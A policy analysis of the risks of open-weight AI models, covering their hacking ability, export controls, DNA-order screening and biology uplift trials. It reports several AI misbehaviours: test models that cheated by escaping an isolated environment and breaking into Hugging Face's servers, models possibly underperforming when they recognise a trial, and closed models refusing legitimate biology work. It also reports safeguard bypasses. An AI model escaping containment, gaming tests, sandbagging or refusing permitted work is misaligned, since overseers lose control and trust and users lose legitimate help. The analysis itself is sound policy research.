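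*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that, in Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 could build complete working exploits without human help, the ability that had led Anthropic to restrict Mythos Preview five months earlier. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests but never succeeded against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic was testing a competitor's model, but CAISI had seen something similar in GLM-5.2, which refused most openly malicious requests but never refused any of ten exploit-building tasks.

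Epoch AI estimates a slightly longer gap than AISI does. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that GLM-5.3 scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI found an average gap of only four months in general ability since January 2026, so open models seem to lag more at hacking than at other work.

The best closed models have since improved again. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reported that both OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

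AISI again switched off the safeguards, and nobody was defending the network. One Windows protection was off, the machines lacked recent patches, and a badly configured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British agency that advises organisations on cyber defence, warned against taking the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. But AISI considers the result a lower bound on what the models can do.

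### What a gap of months is worth

AISI calls the gap between closed and open models "preparation time", during which defenders with access to the best closed models can act before anyone can download an equivalent. Suppose defenders use a restricted model to find 1,000 serious flaws, and maintainers fix 100 a month. If an equally capable open model appears after seven months, 300 of those flaws will still be unfixed, compared with 600 if it appears after four.

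The harm therefore depends on how quickly flaws are fixed as well as on the length of the gap. Project Glasswing's partners found more than 10,000 flaws during their head start, as Fasano and colleagues point out, but by early November maintainers had not fixed most of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to open-source projects. Paying for more maintainers could reduce the harm as much as a longer gap would.

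Defenders can also estimate when the gap will end. Four to seven months after Mythos Preview's announcement in April 2026 is August to November, and Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights at the end of August. If the same interval follows AISI's announcement on 1 December, anyone could download a model that can solve Zero Energy between April and July 2027. The date could be earlier, since OpenAI's models existed before AISI published its results, or later if open developers struggle to repeat the latest jump.

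The benefit of blocking an open model also depends on how soon another developer will release an equally capable one. Suppose a new open model would add $20 million of harm a month, and a rival will publish its equal three months later. Blocking the first model prevents $60 million of harm. An official who assumed that blocking it would prevent a full year of harm would estimate $240 million. The answer depends on the baseline, as it did for NTIA in 2024.

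### Safeguards that do not last

Removing an open-weight model's refusals is easy and common. CBS News reported that Hugging Face listed more than 8,000 models under the search term for versions altered in this way. Filters shipped alongside the weights are even weaker, because users can leave them out. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with its built-in refusals intact, so the results show how easily people can misuse the model by asking. Misuse would be easier after removing those refusals.

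A developer who regrets a release has few options. According to AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, removing the download page can slow the spread, and publishing a better and safer model may persuade people to drop the old one. Neither step stops a criminal who already has a copy from using it. The value of m for an open model in the decision rule therefore depends mainly on what the developer does before release and what other people do afterwards.

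A developer can filter the training data before releasing a model. AISI and its research partners found this more than ten times as effective at resisting deliberate retraining as defences added later. Moonshot tried it with Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, removing hacking data from the training material while keeping general coding skills. The filtered model scored 81.0% on the company's own hacking test, compared with 90.5% for a similar unfiltered version, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. The filtered model was still better at hacking than Kimi K3. A model that understands code well can probably work out much about hacking that it was never taught.

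Few developers test for what happens after release. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, a RAND study by Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), sets out four criteria for evaluating open-weight models, because most existing practice assumes that the developer keeps control of the model. The study covers 37 families of open models released from the start of 2025 to April 2026, of which one met all four criteria and most met none. A regulator trying to estimate H for a typical open model would therefore have little evidence when the developer published the weights. AISI recommends giving auditors full access before release so that they can retrain the model for harmful uses themselves and measure the worst case.

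### What other people can do

After a capable open model is released, possible victims have to do most of the defensive work. In December, the NCSC told organisations to fix flaws within hours instead of days, disconnect systems that don't need to be online, and retire old systems that nobody can patch or monitor, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. Haigh acknowledged that none of this advice was new. Large organisations may manage it, but many small ones have failed to follow the same advice for years.

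Hosting companies have some control over the largest models. At one byte per parameter, Kimi K3 takes up 2.8 terabytes, far more than a home computer can hold in memory. Most criminals would have to rent the hardware, and a hosting company can check its customers and close accounts. This control is weaker for GLM-5.3, the model CAISI rated most dangerous. It has 320 billion parameters, about a ninth as many as Kimi K3, so it is much easier to run in private.

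Investigators can sometimes identify the tools and people behind an attack. Researchers at the security firm CrowdStrike said in October that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. Arrests take longer. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that a British court sentenced two leading members of the hacking group Scattered Spider in July 2026 for breaking into Transport for London's network in 2024. If open models make attacks much faster while investigations still take two years, the police will stop a smaller share of the harm.

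### The break-in at Hugging Face

The best evidence for the benefit of open weights comes from an attack by closed models. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, with their safeguards reduced. In an attempt to cheat on the test, the models broke out of an environment that OpenAI believed was isolated, obtained credentials, exploited a previously unknown flaw and reached Hugging Face's servers.

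Hugging Face's staff wanted to use AI to investigate the attack. This required sending real attack commands to a model, and the closed models' safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff instead ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines, which also kept sensitive records in-house. The model processed more than 17,000 recorded events, reconstructed the order of the attack, listed the passwords and keys that the intruders had touched, and separated real damage from decoys. The company said this took hours instead of days.

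Part of this benefit would disappear if closed developers vetted security teams in advance. GLM-5.2 was several months behind the leading models when it sorted the 17,000 log entries, so the task did not require the best hacking model. A later model with its attack skills filtered out might also be able to do it. So the case shows a large loss from banning open weights altogether, and a much smaller one from restricting only the models that are best at attacking.

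Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues that the systems that stopped one attack could fend off millions more. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Papadatos, of the safety group SaferAI, calls this overstated because a hospital can't change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can. Both may be right about different defenders, since Hugging Face has AI engineers and its own hardware, which few hospitals have.

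### Cost, independence and competition

Open models are also cheaper. A full-length attempt at one of AISI's simulated attacks cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. Lower prices make it easier for small firms to test their own networks and for criminals to attack many networks.

A company that holds a model's weights can also keep using the model if its supplier changes it, retires it or loses permission to provide it. Anthropic lost that permission for its foreign customers in June. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend open models to smaller countries as a hedge against such a restriction, but they warn that Washington or Beijing could restrict those models too.

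Kimi K3 came close to the leading American models at a fraction of the cost, which puts pressure on the prices that closed developers can charge. It is less clear who will keep paying for open models. Artzi (2026), in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, points out that volunteers can write open-source software in their own time, but training a model requires expensive chips and electricity. Chinese state support may cover some of the cost. Closed developers may also bear part of it if Chinese companies have relied on distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. In that case, a ban on open weights would deprive users of a benefit that closed developers had partly paid for.

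### The letter and Amodei's reply

Reports in July that the administration might ban Chinese open models prompted Microsoft to organise an open letter, dated 24 July. According to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026), 235 companies had signed by early August, including Nvidia and Amazon. Google and OpenAI did not sign at first but joined later.

The companies accepted that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" but opposed prohibiting them. They argued that closed models are not inherently safe, because they can be stolen and can fail in ways outsiders cannot see, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. They said that outside researchers can examine open models and find their weaknesses, and that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. They also defended distillation as a common technique that policymakers should not confuse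 with theft.

Anthropic did not sign, and critics including David Sacks accused it of using safety to protect its business. In Anthropic's 27 July reply, Amodei wrote that the company had never advocated a ban and that open models without dangerous abilities were a public good. He argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would shield companies like his from competition and do nothing about misuse, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". In the decision rule, such a ban has a large L and an e close to zero.

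Amodei's main fear was that an authoritarian government would build stronger models than the United States and use them for war or repression. That danger is the same whether or not the weights are public. His second concern was misuse, where he thought open models might be riskier than closed ones. He wanted tighter controls on advanced chips, a crackdown on large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He also thought broad access was at least as likely to favor attackers as defenders, and wanted tests to settle the question.

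The letter and the reply both oppose a ban, and both favor targeted rules against abusive distillation. Their practical disagreement is about testing, because a mandatory test matters only if a model can fail it. An American regulator could not stop the release of a Chinese open model that failed, and Amodei accepts that testing would need China's cooperation to work.

Each side also has money at stake. Anthropic sells access to closed models. Nvidia gains if many companies train and run models and none grows large enough to design its own chips, as Artzi observes. OpenAI signed the letter in July, and in mid-August its president, Greg Brockman, was publicly warning about open models whose hacking skills are close to those of the best models, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

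### Waiting for a first disaster

Astral Codex Ten's advice that campaigning about criminal hacking can wait comes from a post about this dispute. The post predicts that the government will ban open models after they cause billions of dollars of damage, and that campaigning for a ban now would fail because the companies on the other side are powerful and sincere. It also gives a reason to hope the prediction is wrong, which is that open weights are one of the few ways for people to own their AI instead of renting it on a company's terms. Their defenders therefore deserve the chance to show that the harm can be managed.

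The weak point is the ban at the end, which would stop new releases but leave every published model in circulation. Each release therefore makes waiting riskier. That risk may be tolerable for hacking, because an old model becomes much less useful to criminals if maintainers fix the flaws it can find.

Governments may also fail to recognise the first disaster. The Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department had all recently suffered AI-assisted attacks, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). No ban followed those attacks. Attackers can also use closed models, as the Chinese group did with Anthropic's in 2025, so one attack might not turn officials against open weights in particular. The warnings may come as a long series of medium-sized losses, none large enough to force a decision.

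### What Washington did

The US government threatened Chinese developers several times but had not restricted their open models by mid-October. In June an interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, which bars American exporters from supplying listed foreign organisations without a licence. The administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). In late July White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling American models on a large scale, and Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions and listings were "on the table".

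Listing Moonshot would limit what Americans could sell to it, but would not by itself remove Kimi K3 from anyone's computer. A crackdown on distillation might slow the next model, but experts disagree about how much. Amodei credits distillation with bringing Chinese developers to within a few months of the leaders. Dean Ball of OpenAI doubted that distillation could explain Kimi K3's performance, although his employer would gain from the opposite conclusion.

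By October there was still no listing and no general ban. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes narrower measures: limits on government purchases of Chinese models, American companies' technical defences against distillation, and support for American open models. In August the government had also exempted open models from its voluntary tests.

On 16 November the Commerce Department restricted access to computing power. Overseas data centres that serve companies in China, Russia and some other countries must now identify who is using their advanced American chips. Exporters also need extra licences to sell chips to five countries where the department sees a high risk of diversion, according to Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech*. The rules are close to one of Amodei's proposals. They cannot affect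 Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3, which already exist, but they could lengthen the gap for later models by making them harder to train. China's foreign ministry called the rules economic coercion.

### What Beijing did

Chinese officials have their own reasons to worry about criminal use of openly available models. In September 2025 the country's main AI standards body listed the abuse of open-source models among the risks of AI in a non-binding framework, according to *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025). On 16 October 2026 two ministries proposed export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI. The commerce ministry cited the danger of criminals or other non-state groups attacking infrastructure, defence industries and government systems, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*.

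The draft would ban the export of AI that is very good at writing and running malicious code or evading security defences. Other leading models would need a licence if they had at least 2 trillion parameters, used more than a set amount of computing in training, or ranked in the top ten on a recognised leaderboard, according to Colville, in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*. From the day of the announcement, before the draft was final, companies had to register transfers of any of the 40 technologies before sending them abroad, which no earlier revision of the list had required, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

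Developers have already become more cautious. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without the weights, and that Tencent cut hacking functions from its Hy4 model before publishing it in November. Moonshot had announced the filtering of Kimi K3.1 Pro about a week after the draft appeared, saying it did not want to release weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

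Beijing is better placed than Washington to make a restriction work. Chinese companies publish the strongest open models, so their government can act before release, when nobody else has a copy. In the decision rule, e could be high for a Chinese restriction, whereas it would be close to zero for an American ban. The Chinese restriction's e would still fall over time if developers elsewhere published equally capable models.

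The draft may not use that advantage. It exempts open-source technology that is already public and would streamline procedures for other open-source exports, for example through automatic licences. Colville asks whether those licences would be a real check or just extra paperwork. The size threshold would also miss GLM-5.3, which has 320 billion parameters. The other licensing tests or the ban on offensive hacking tools could still cover such a model, but only if officials measured its abilities before its developer published the weights.

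## AI help with biological weapons and the screening of DNA orders

AISI and CAISI could measure Kimi K3's hacking skill by letting it attack practice networks. Nobody can safely run the equivalent test for biological weapons, and real attacks are too rare to provide enough data. Researchers therefore measure uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with an AI model than with the tools they already had.

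In a typical trial, researchers randomly assign volunteers to use either the internet alone, which is the baseline, or the internet and a model. If 3% of the baseline group and 6% of the model group complete the task, the uplift is 2. The marginal risk, H, is the expected harm without AI multiplied by one less than the uplift, so an uplift of 2 doubles the expected harm and an uplift of 1 adds nothing. A trial can estimate the uplift but not the expected harm without AI.

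### From written plans to the laboratory

In 2024 RAND asked 15 small teams to plan a biological attack, some with a language model and some with only the internet. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares earlier studies, reports no significant difference between the two groups' plans (p = 0.64). The models refused some teams' requests. OpenAI's trial that year used a version of GPT-4 that refused fewer requests. The model raised the accuracy of 50 biologists with doctorates by 0.88 points out of ten, and that of 50 students by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. Trials this small could have missed a moderate effect, and the models are long out of date.

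Later studies found that AI helped much more with tasks that involved no lab work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports on 57 novices who worked on eight sets of biology problems, spending up to 13 hours on the longest. Novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four sets where experts had taken the same test without AI. The models alone often beat the novices using them, so the novices were not getting the best out of them. Only ten of the 57 did the written tests, though each did many.

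AISI also tested written plans and checked their feasibility in a laboratory. With AI, non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus as with the internet alone, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*.

The largest laboratory trial had a very different result. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), 153 people with little or no laboratory experience spent eight weeks on five tasks that resemble the work of building a virus. The researchers used a harmless virus and taught the participants only laboratory safety and the basics of using AI models. Seventy-seven participants could use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off, and the other 76 had only the internet. Four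 people in the AI group (5%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (7%). Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 27% with AI and 12% without.

The models did help people get further. Participants with AI did better on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked and completed the cell-growing task about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

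Biologists often blame such failures on a lack of hands-on skill, which is hard to teach through text. But the testing group SecureBio and RAND read the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models had often given wrong advice, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*. A newer model could fix that part of the problem even if participants' hands-on skill did not improve.

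### What a null result in novices shows

The laboratory result is good evidence against a huge effect in mid-2025 but weak evidence against a modest one. Active Site, which ran the trial, explains in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that when only about 6% of people succeed, one or two lucky participants can change the result. Hong and colleagues calculated that their trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

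Participants in the trial also worked in a stocked laboratory and, unlike a real attacker, did not have to obtain materials or combine the steps into one project. These omissions make it harder to argue that novices could build a weapon, with or without AI. However, the models have improved since the trial. Staff at Sentinel Bio, a charity that funds biosecurity work and helped pay for the trial, think later trials of this kind will probably find an effect, according to IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026).

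Novices may not be the most worrying attackers. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) argues that researchers should report uplift separately for each type of attacker. Lone attackers gain information but lack skills and equipment, which an organised group can pool. Insiders already have access to a laboratory. A state may gain proportionally little from a model, but it may do far more with a small improvement than other attackers could.

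Fewer trials have tested trained people. In 2026 Anthropic asked biologists with doctorates to plan a catastrophic biological event. Those with Mythos Preview scored 0.64 on average and those with only the internet scored 0.37, although graders thought no plan was fully workable. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) states that only Anthropic runs such trials with experts and that outsiders cannot replicate them. It adds that a model that recognises a trial may perform below its ability.

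The 2026 comparison of earlier studies also reports a new trial of 527 teams, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, in which 67 experts graded the work without knowing which teams had used AI. Overall uplift stayed below the trial's danger threshold, and biology was the least worrying of the four. Zhang and colleagues found a fourfold gain, but they measured correct answers to biology questions, and a novice can answer far more of those correctly and still write a plan that experts reject.

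### Open models compared with what

Before publishing the weights of GPT-OSS in August 2025, OpenAI retrained a copy to be as capable as possible at dangerous tasks, to see what someone determined to misuse the model could achieve. GPT-OSS scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on questions about practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). Open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well. The best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate of expert performance.

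GPT-OSS added little risk compared with other open models, which favoured releasing it. But when releases are judged by this comparison, a series of them can raise the total risk without any one appearing to. Each of these open models gives an attacker something that a closed model with working safeguards does not, because it has nearly the same knowledge and its users can remove the refusals.

RAND's 2026 study of several open models looked at how hard it is to remove their safeguards. Steph Guerra, who leads RAND's research on AI and biotechnology, said in an interview RAND published that the models were about as capable as the leading closed ones, and that removing their safeguards was "actually pretty trivial and low-cost". She also called getting information from a model one small step on a long path to an attack.

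*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a November 2026 test that compared two open models, Kimi K3 and Beam. Twenty people had five hours to write a plan for recreating a historical pandemic virus, ten using Kimi K3 and ten using Beam. The Kimi K3 users averaged 6.6 and the Beam users 0.4, but 17 of the 20 scored zero. Beam's developer concluded that neither model materially helps novices. The test had no internet-only group, so it could not measure uplift. The developer also relied on the median, which is the wrong statistic here. If one success could cause a catastrophe, the two Kimi K3 users who scored above zero matter more than the eight who did not.

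### The steps after information

Guerra notes that an attacker who has received advice must still obtain materials; design, build and test the biological agent; turn it into a weapon; and release it. Suppose there are four such steps, and an attacker has a one-in-ten chance of completing each. The chance of completing all four is one in 10,000. A model that doubles the chance at one step raises this to two in 10,000, and a model that doubles it at every step raises it to 16 in 10,000. So the danger depends on whether AI helps with the practical steps as well as the planning.

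Each step also gives someone else a chance to stop the attack. RAND recommends four layers of defence: controlling access to dangerous information, controlling materials, monitoring for misuse, and responding to an attack quickly enough to identify the culprit. Guerra thinks model safeguards might stop a lone attacker but would not slow a state with a weapons programme, though early detection might deter such a state.

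The best-developed control on materials is the screening of DNA orders. Laboratories routinely email a genetic sequence to a company, which makes the DNA and posts it back. Companies that screen orders compare each sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins. If they find a match, they check who the customer is and why the customer wants the DNA before deciding whether to make it. An analysis by Sentinel Bio staff, published by the American think tank IFP, compared more than 200 possible points of control, from pipettes to safety cabinets. It found DNA orders the most promising because, unlike a pipette order, a DNA order reveals both what someone wants to make and who they are.

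Screening DNA orders would not stop a person who obtains a live pathogen from a laboratory. No one is known to have built a biological weapon from synthetic DNA, which is one reason companies have been slow to pay for screening.

### Who has to screen

The American government issued voluntary screening guidance in 2010 and later made screening a condition of federal research funding, but President Trump's executive order of May 2025 reversed this and left the rules uncertain, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). The replacement came on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, by two biosecurity specialists at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, sets out its terms. Researchers with federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines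 that make them, only from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA, check customers' identities, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop machines must run only jobs that an approved screening program has authorised.

Penalties include losing federal funding for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole institution. The policy takes full effect in October 2027. It does not cover companies, private laboratories or individuals who take no federal money. In the decision rule, it therefore adds little mitigation for the buyers who worry people most, such as terrorists, who are unlikely to have federal research grants. It helps with them mainly if suppliers decide it is simpler to screen everyone.

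*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), citing an article in *Science*, reports that three American biosecurity experts welcomed the policy but described other gaps. Kevin Esvelt of MIT worried about orders below the 50-unit limit. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins noted that the rules leave out benchtop machines already in laboratories. Drew Endy of Stanford doubted that the standards agency responsible for the testing would get enough money.

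A Senate bill introduced in January would require all gene synthesis providers to screen orders and customers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*, and the House has its own version. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed a letter in June asking for such a law, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). DNA manufacturers signed it too. Jason Gammack, who runs a DNA manufacturer, explains in *It’s Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that a company that skips screening can win the orders a careful rival turns away.

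Britain and the European Union are also moving towards compulsory screening, but neither had a mandate in force when IFP reviewed the rules in June 2026. Britain's 2025 biological security strategy made it a priority, and the EU included it in its planned Biotech Act, which otherwise mostly loosens regulation. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expects American purchasing rules to spread screening abroad even without a treaty. In one early sign of this, a German supplier told IFP that it had adopted better screening because its customers wanted to qualify for American grants.

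About 200 companies sell gene-length DNA, of which 33% are in China, 25% in the United States and 11% in the EU. Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of providers to screen orders by 2030. Its staff do not say what share screen now, but they say voluntary screening has not reached a critical mass. In their model, screening achieves little until more than about half of companies do it. Compulsory screening in the United States and the EU would cover only 36% of companies. Adding China would bring the total to 69%, so a strong system probably needs Chinese participation.

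### How well screening works

Gammack thinks one careless company can undermine screening by the rest. Sentinel Bio's staff disagree. They compare screening to a radio tracker that some American car owners hid in their cars in the 1980s and 1990s. Fewer than 2% of cars had one, yet thefts fell sharply in the cities where it was introduced, because thieves could not tell which cars would lead the police to them.

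Suppose 80% of companies screen orders and each of those catches 90% of dangerous ones. An attacker who picks a company at random has a 72% chance of failing. If nobody reports the failure, he can try again, and his chance of getting through at least once in two attempts is 48%. If the first company reports him to the police, he may never make a second attempt. If he knows which companies do not screen, he can order from one of them, and screening by the other 80% does not stop him. Sentinel Bio therefore opposes publishing lists of companies that screen. That position is hard to reconcile with the new American policy, because researchers need to know which suppliers are certified.

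A 2025 study found that many companies shipped potentially dangerous sequences without adequate screening. Critics disputed its methods, but Sentinel Bio's staff say that unpublished studies, one of which they worked on, support the general finding. The staff also had a short piece of the Ebola virus genome delivered to a shared office without being asked any questions.

AI can also redesign a protein so that the matching DNA no longer resembles anything on the list. In October 2025 researchers reported in *Science* that some redesigned sequences had passed the screening software in computer tests. The software companies released fixes before the paper came out, according to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*. Later experiments on harmless proteins found that redesigned versions did not reliably keep working. But by November 2026 Sentinel Bio thought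 AI agents might make many current screening methods inadequate without further repairs. Screening only gene-length orders was also no longer enough, because of new ways to join short pieces of DNA, according to *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026). Monrad and colleagues accept that screening may become less useful than they had hoped, and say they would drop it if so.

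Screening costs honest buyers little. One study that IFP cites found that checking a customer cost $1.18 with AI help and $14.04 with a human reviewer, while a typical gene-length order costs $70 to $210. For Britain, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and RAND Europe estimated that compulsory screening would bring £3.50 in benefits for every £1 spent, a net gain of £150 million a year. That implies annual costs of about £60 million and benefits of about £210 million. The costs are fairly easy to check, but the benefits depend on how likely a pandemic is and how many pandemics screening would prevent, which nobody has observed.

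### What safeguards cost science

Some benefits of AI in biology are already measurable. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory, where it tested more than 36,000 mixtures of ingredients and cut the cost of making a standard protein by 40%, from $698 to $422 a gram. People still had to keep the laboratory running. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had designed proteins that attach to 14 different targets, an important early step in developing a drug, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026). Anthropic said it was withholding protein design and similar research skills from general users of its most capable model.

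Safeguards also block legitimate questions, since a vaccine researcher and an attacker may ask about the same virus. The blog Astral Codex Ten complained in August that Claude Fable stopped answering when asked about biology, though it had since improved slightly. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study, tested seven models on choosing and running specialised biology software. The leading closed models frequently refused, particularly when a task involved viral proteins.

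Neither example gives a refusal rate for ordinary scientists or measures how much research the refusals delayed, so an analyst has no good estimate of L for strict biology safeguards. *BioTIER* (2026), a set of test questions, does let analysts compare which biology topics different models refuse to discuss. Guerra favours managed access, which gives only verified researchers the most powerful tools and data, and cites the rules that let approved scientists use private human genome data. Anthropic's vetting of biomedical organisations for Mythos 5.2 is a version of managed access. But a user of an open model with its safeguards removed needs no approval, so vetting limits misuse only while the best open models remain less useful to attackers than the closed ones.

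### A probability nobody can measure

Suppose a biological attack would do $10 trillion of damage, and that restricting a model would prevent half of the risk the model still adds after screening and other defences. The restriction would cost $3 billion a year in enforcement and lost research. The table uses the laboratory trial's central estimate of uplift, 1.4, and the top of its range, rounded to 2.6. The chance of an attack without AI is an invented figure.

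| Yearly chance of an attack without AI | Harm prevented per year, uplift of 1.4 | Harm prevented per year, uplift of 2.6 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $20 billion | $80 billion | Restrict |
| 1 in 1,000 | $2 billion | $8 billion | Depends on the uplift |
| 1 in 10,000 | $200 million | $800 million | Leave open |

A better uplift trial would change the decision only in the middle row. In the others, the decision depends on the chance of an attack, which we cannot determine from history. The probability of seeing no attack in 20 years is 98% if the yearly chance is one in 1,000, and 99.8% if it is one in 10,000. Twenty years without an attack would therefore be almost equally good evidence for both, although the expected harm differs by a factor of ten.

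The average is also a weak guide because the damage would be concentrated in rare disasters. At a probability of one in 1,000, the expected damage without AI is $10 billion a year, but nearly every year would have no damage, and then one might have millions of deaths. A government could not use yearly figures to see whether its restriction was working, as it can with fraud or stabbings, and the first bad year would be too late to correct a mistake. Someone who cares more about avoiding a disaster of that size than about preventing the same total damage in small losses could reasonably demand more protection than the formula recommends. How much more is a value judgement that trials cannot settle.

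### Would a small attack come first?

In Anthropic's reply to the July letter on open weights, Amodei gave biology as an example of a field that may strongly favour attackers over defenders. He feared that capable models might help people weaponise a pandemic virus quickly with widely available materials, while defending against one would take years even in the best case. He cited Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop COVID-19 vaccines. IFP points out that even that record-breaking effort left poor countries waiting more than two years for enough doses. Better DNA screening would weaken one part of his argument by making the materials harder to get.

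Astral Codex Ten replies that past attackers have mostly failed. Among the non-state attacks that Wikipedia lists, the median death toll is zero, and most of the classic agents, such as anthrax, do not spread from person to person. AI will make such attackers twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, so an attack that kills a few people will probably come first and frighten governments into acting. The 2001 anthrax letters suggest how strong the reaction might be. They killed five people, but 32,000 took preventive antibiotics, and cleaning the postal buildings cost over $200 million.

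Whether a small AI-assisted attack gives warning before a catastrophic one depends on how often people try. Suppose a year passes between the point where AI could help someone kill a few people and the point where it could help someone kill millions. If people attempt a biological attack once every two years on average, there is about a 61% chance that nobody tries during that year, and the first sign of the danger could be the catastrophe. With ten attempts a year, a warning is nearly certain. Astral Codex Ten concedes that attacks are rare and AI is improving quickly, but also expects AI to increase the number of attempts.

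Some measures are worth having under either view. Gronvall wants more money for vaccines, hospital preparedness and other defences against pandemics. These defences would reduce the deaths from an attack whether or not a smaller attack came first, and would also help against a natural outbreak, whose probability is much easier to estimate.
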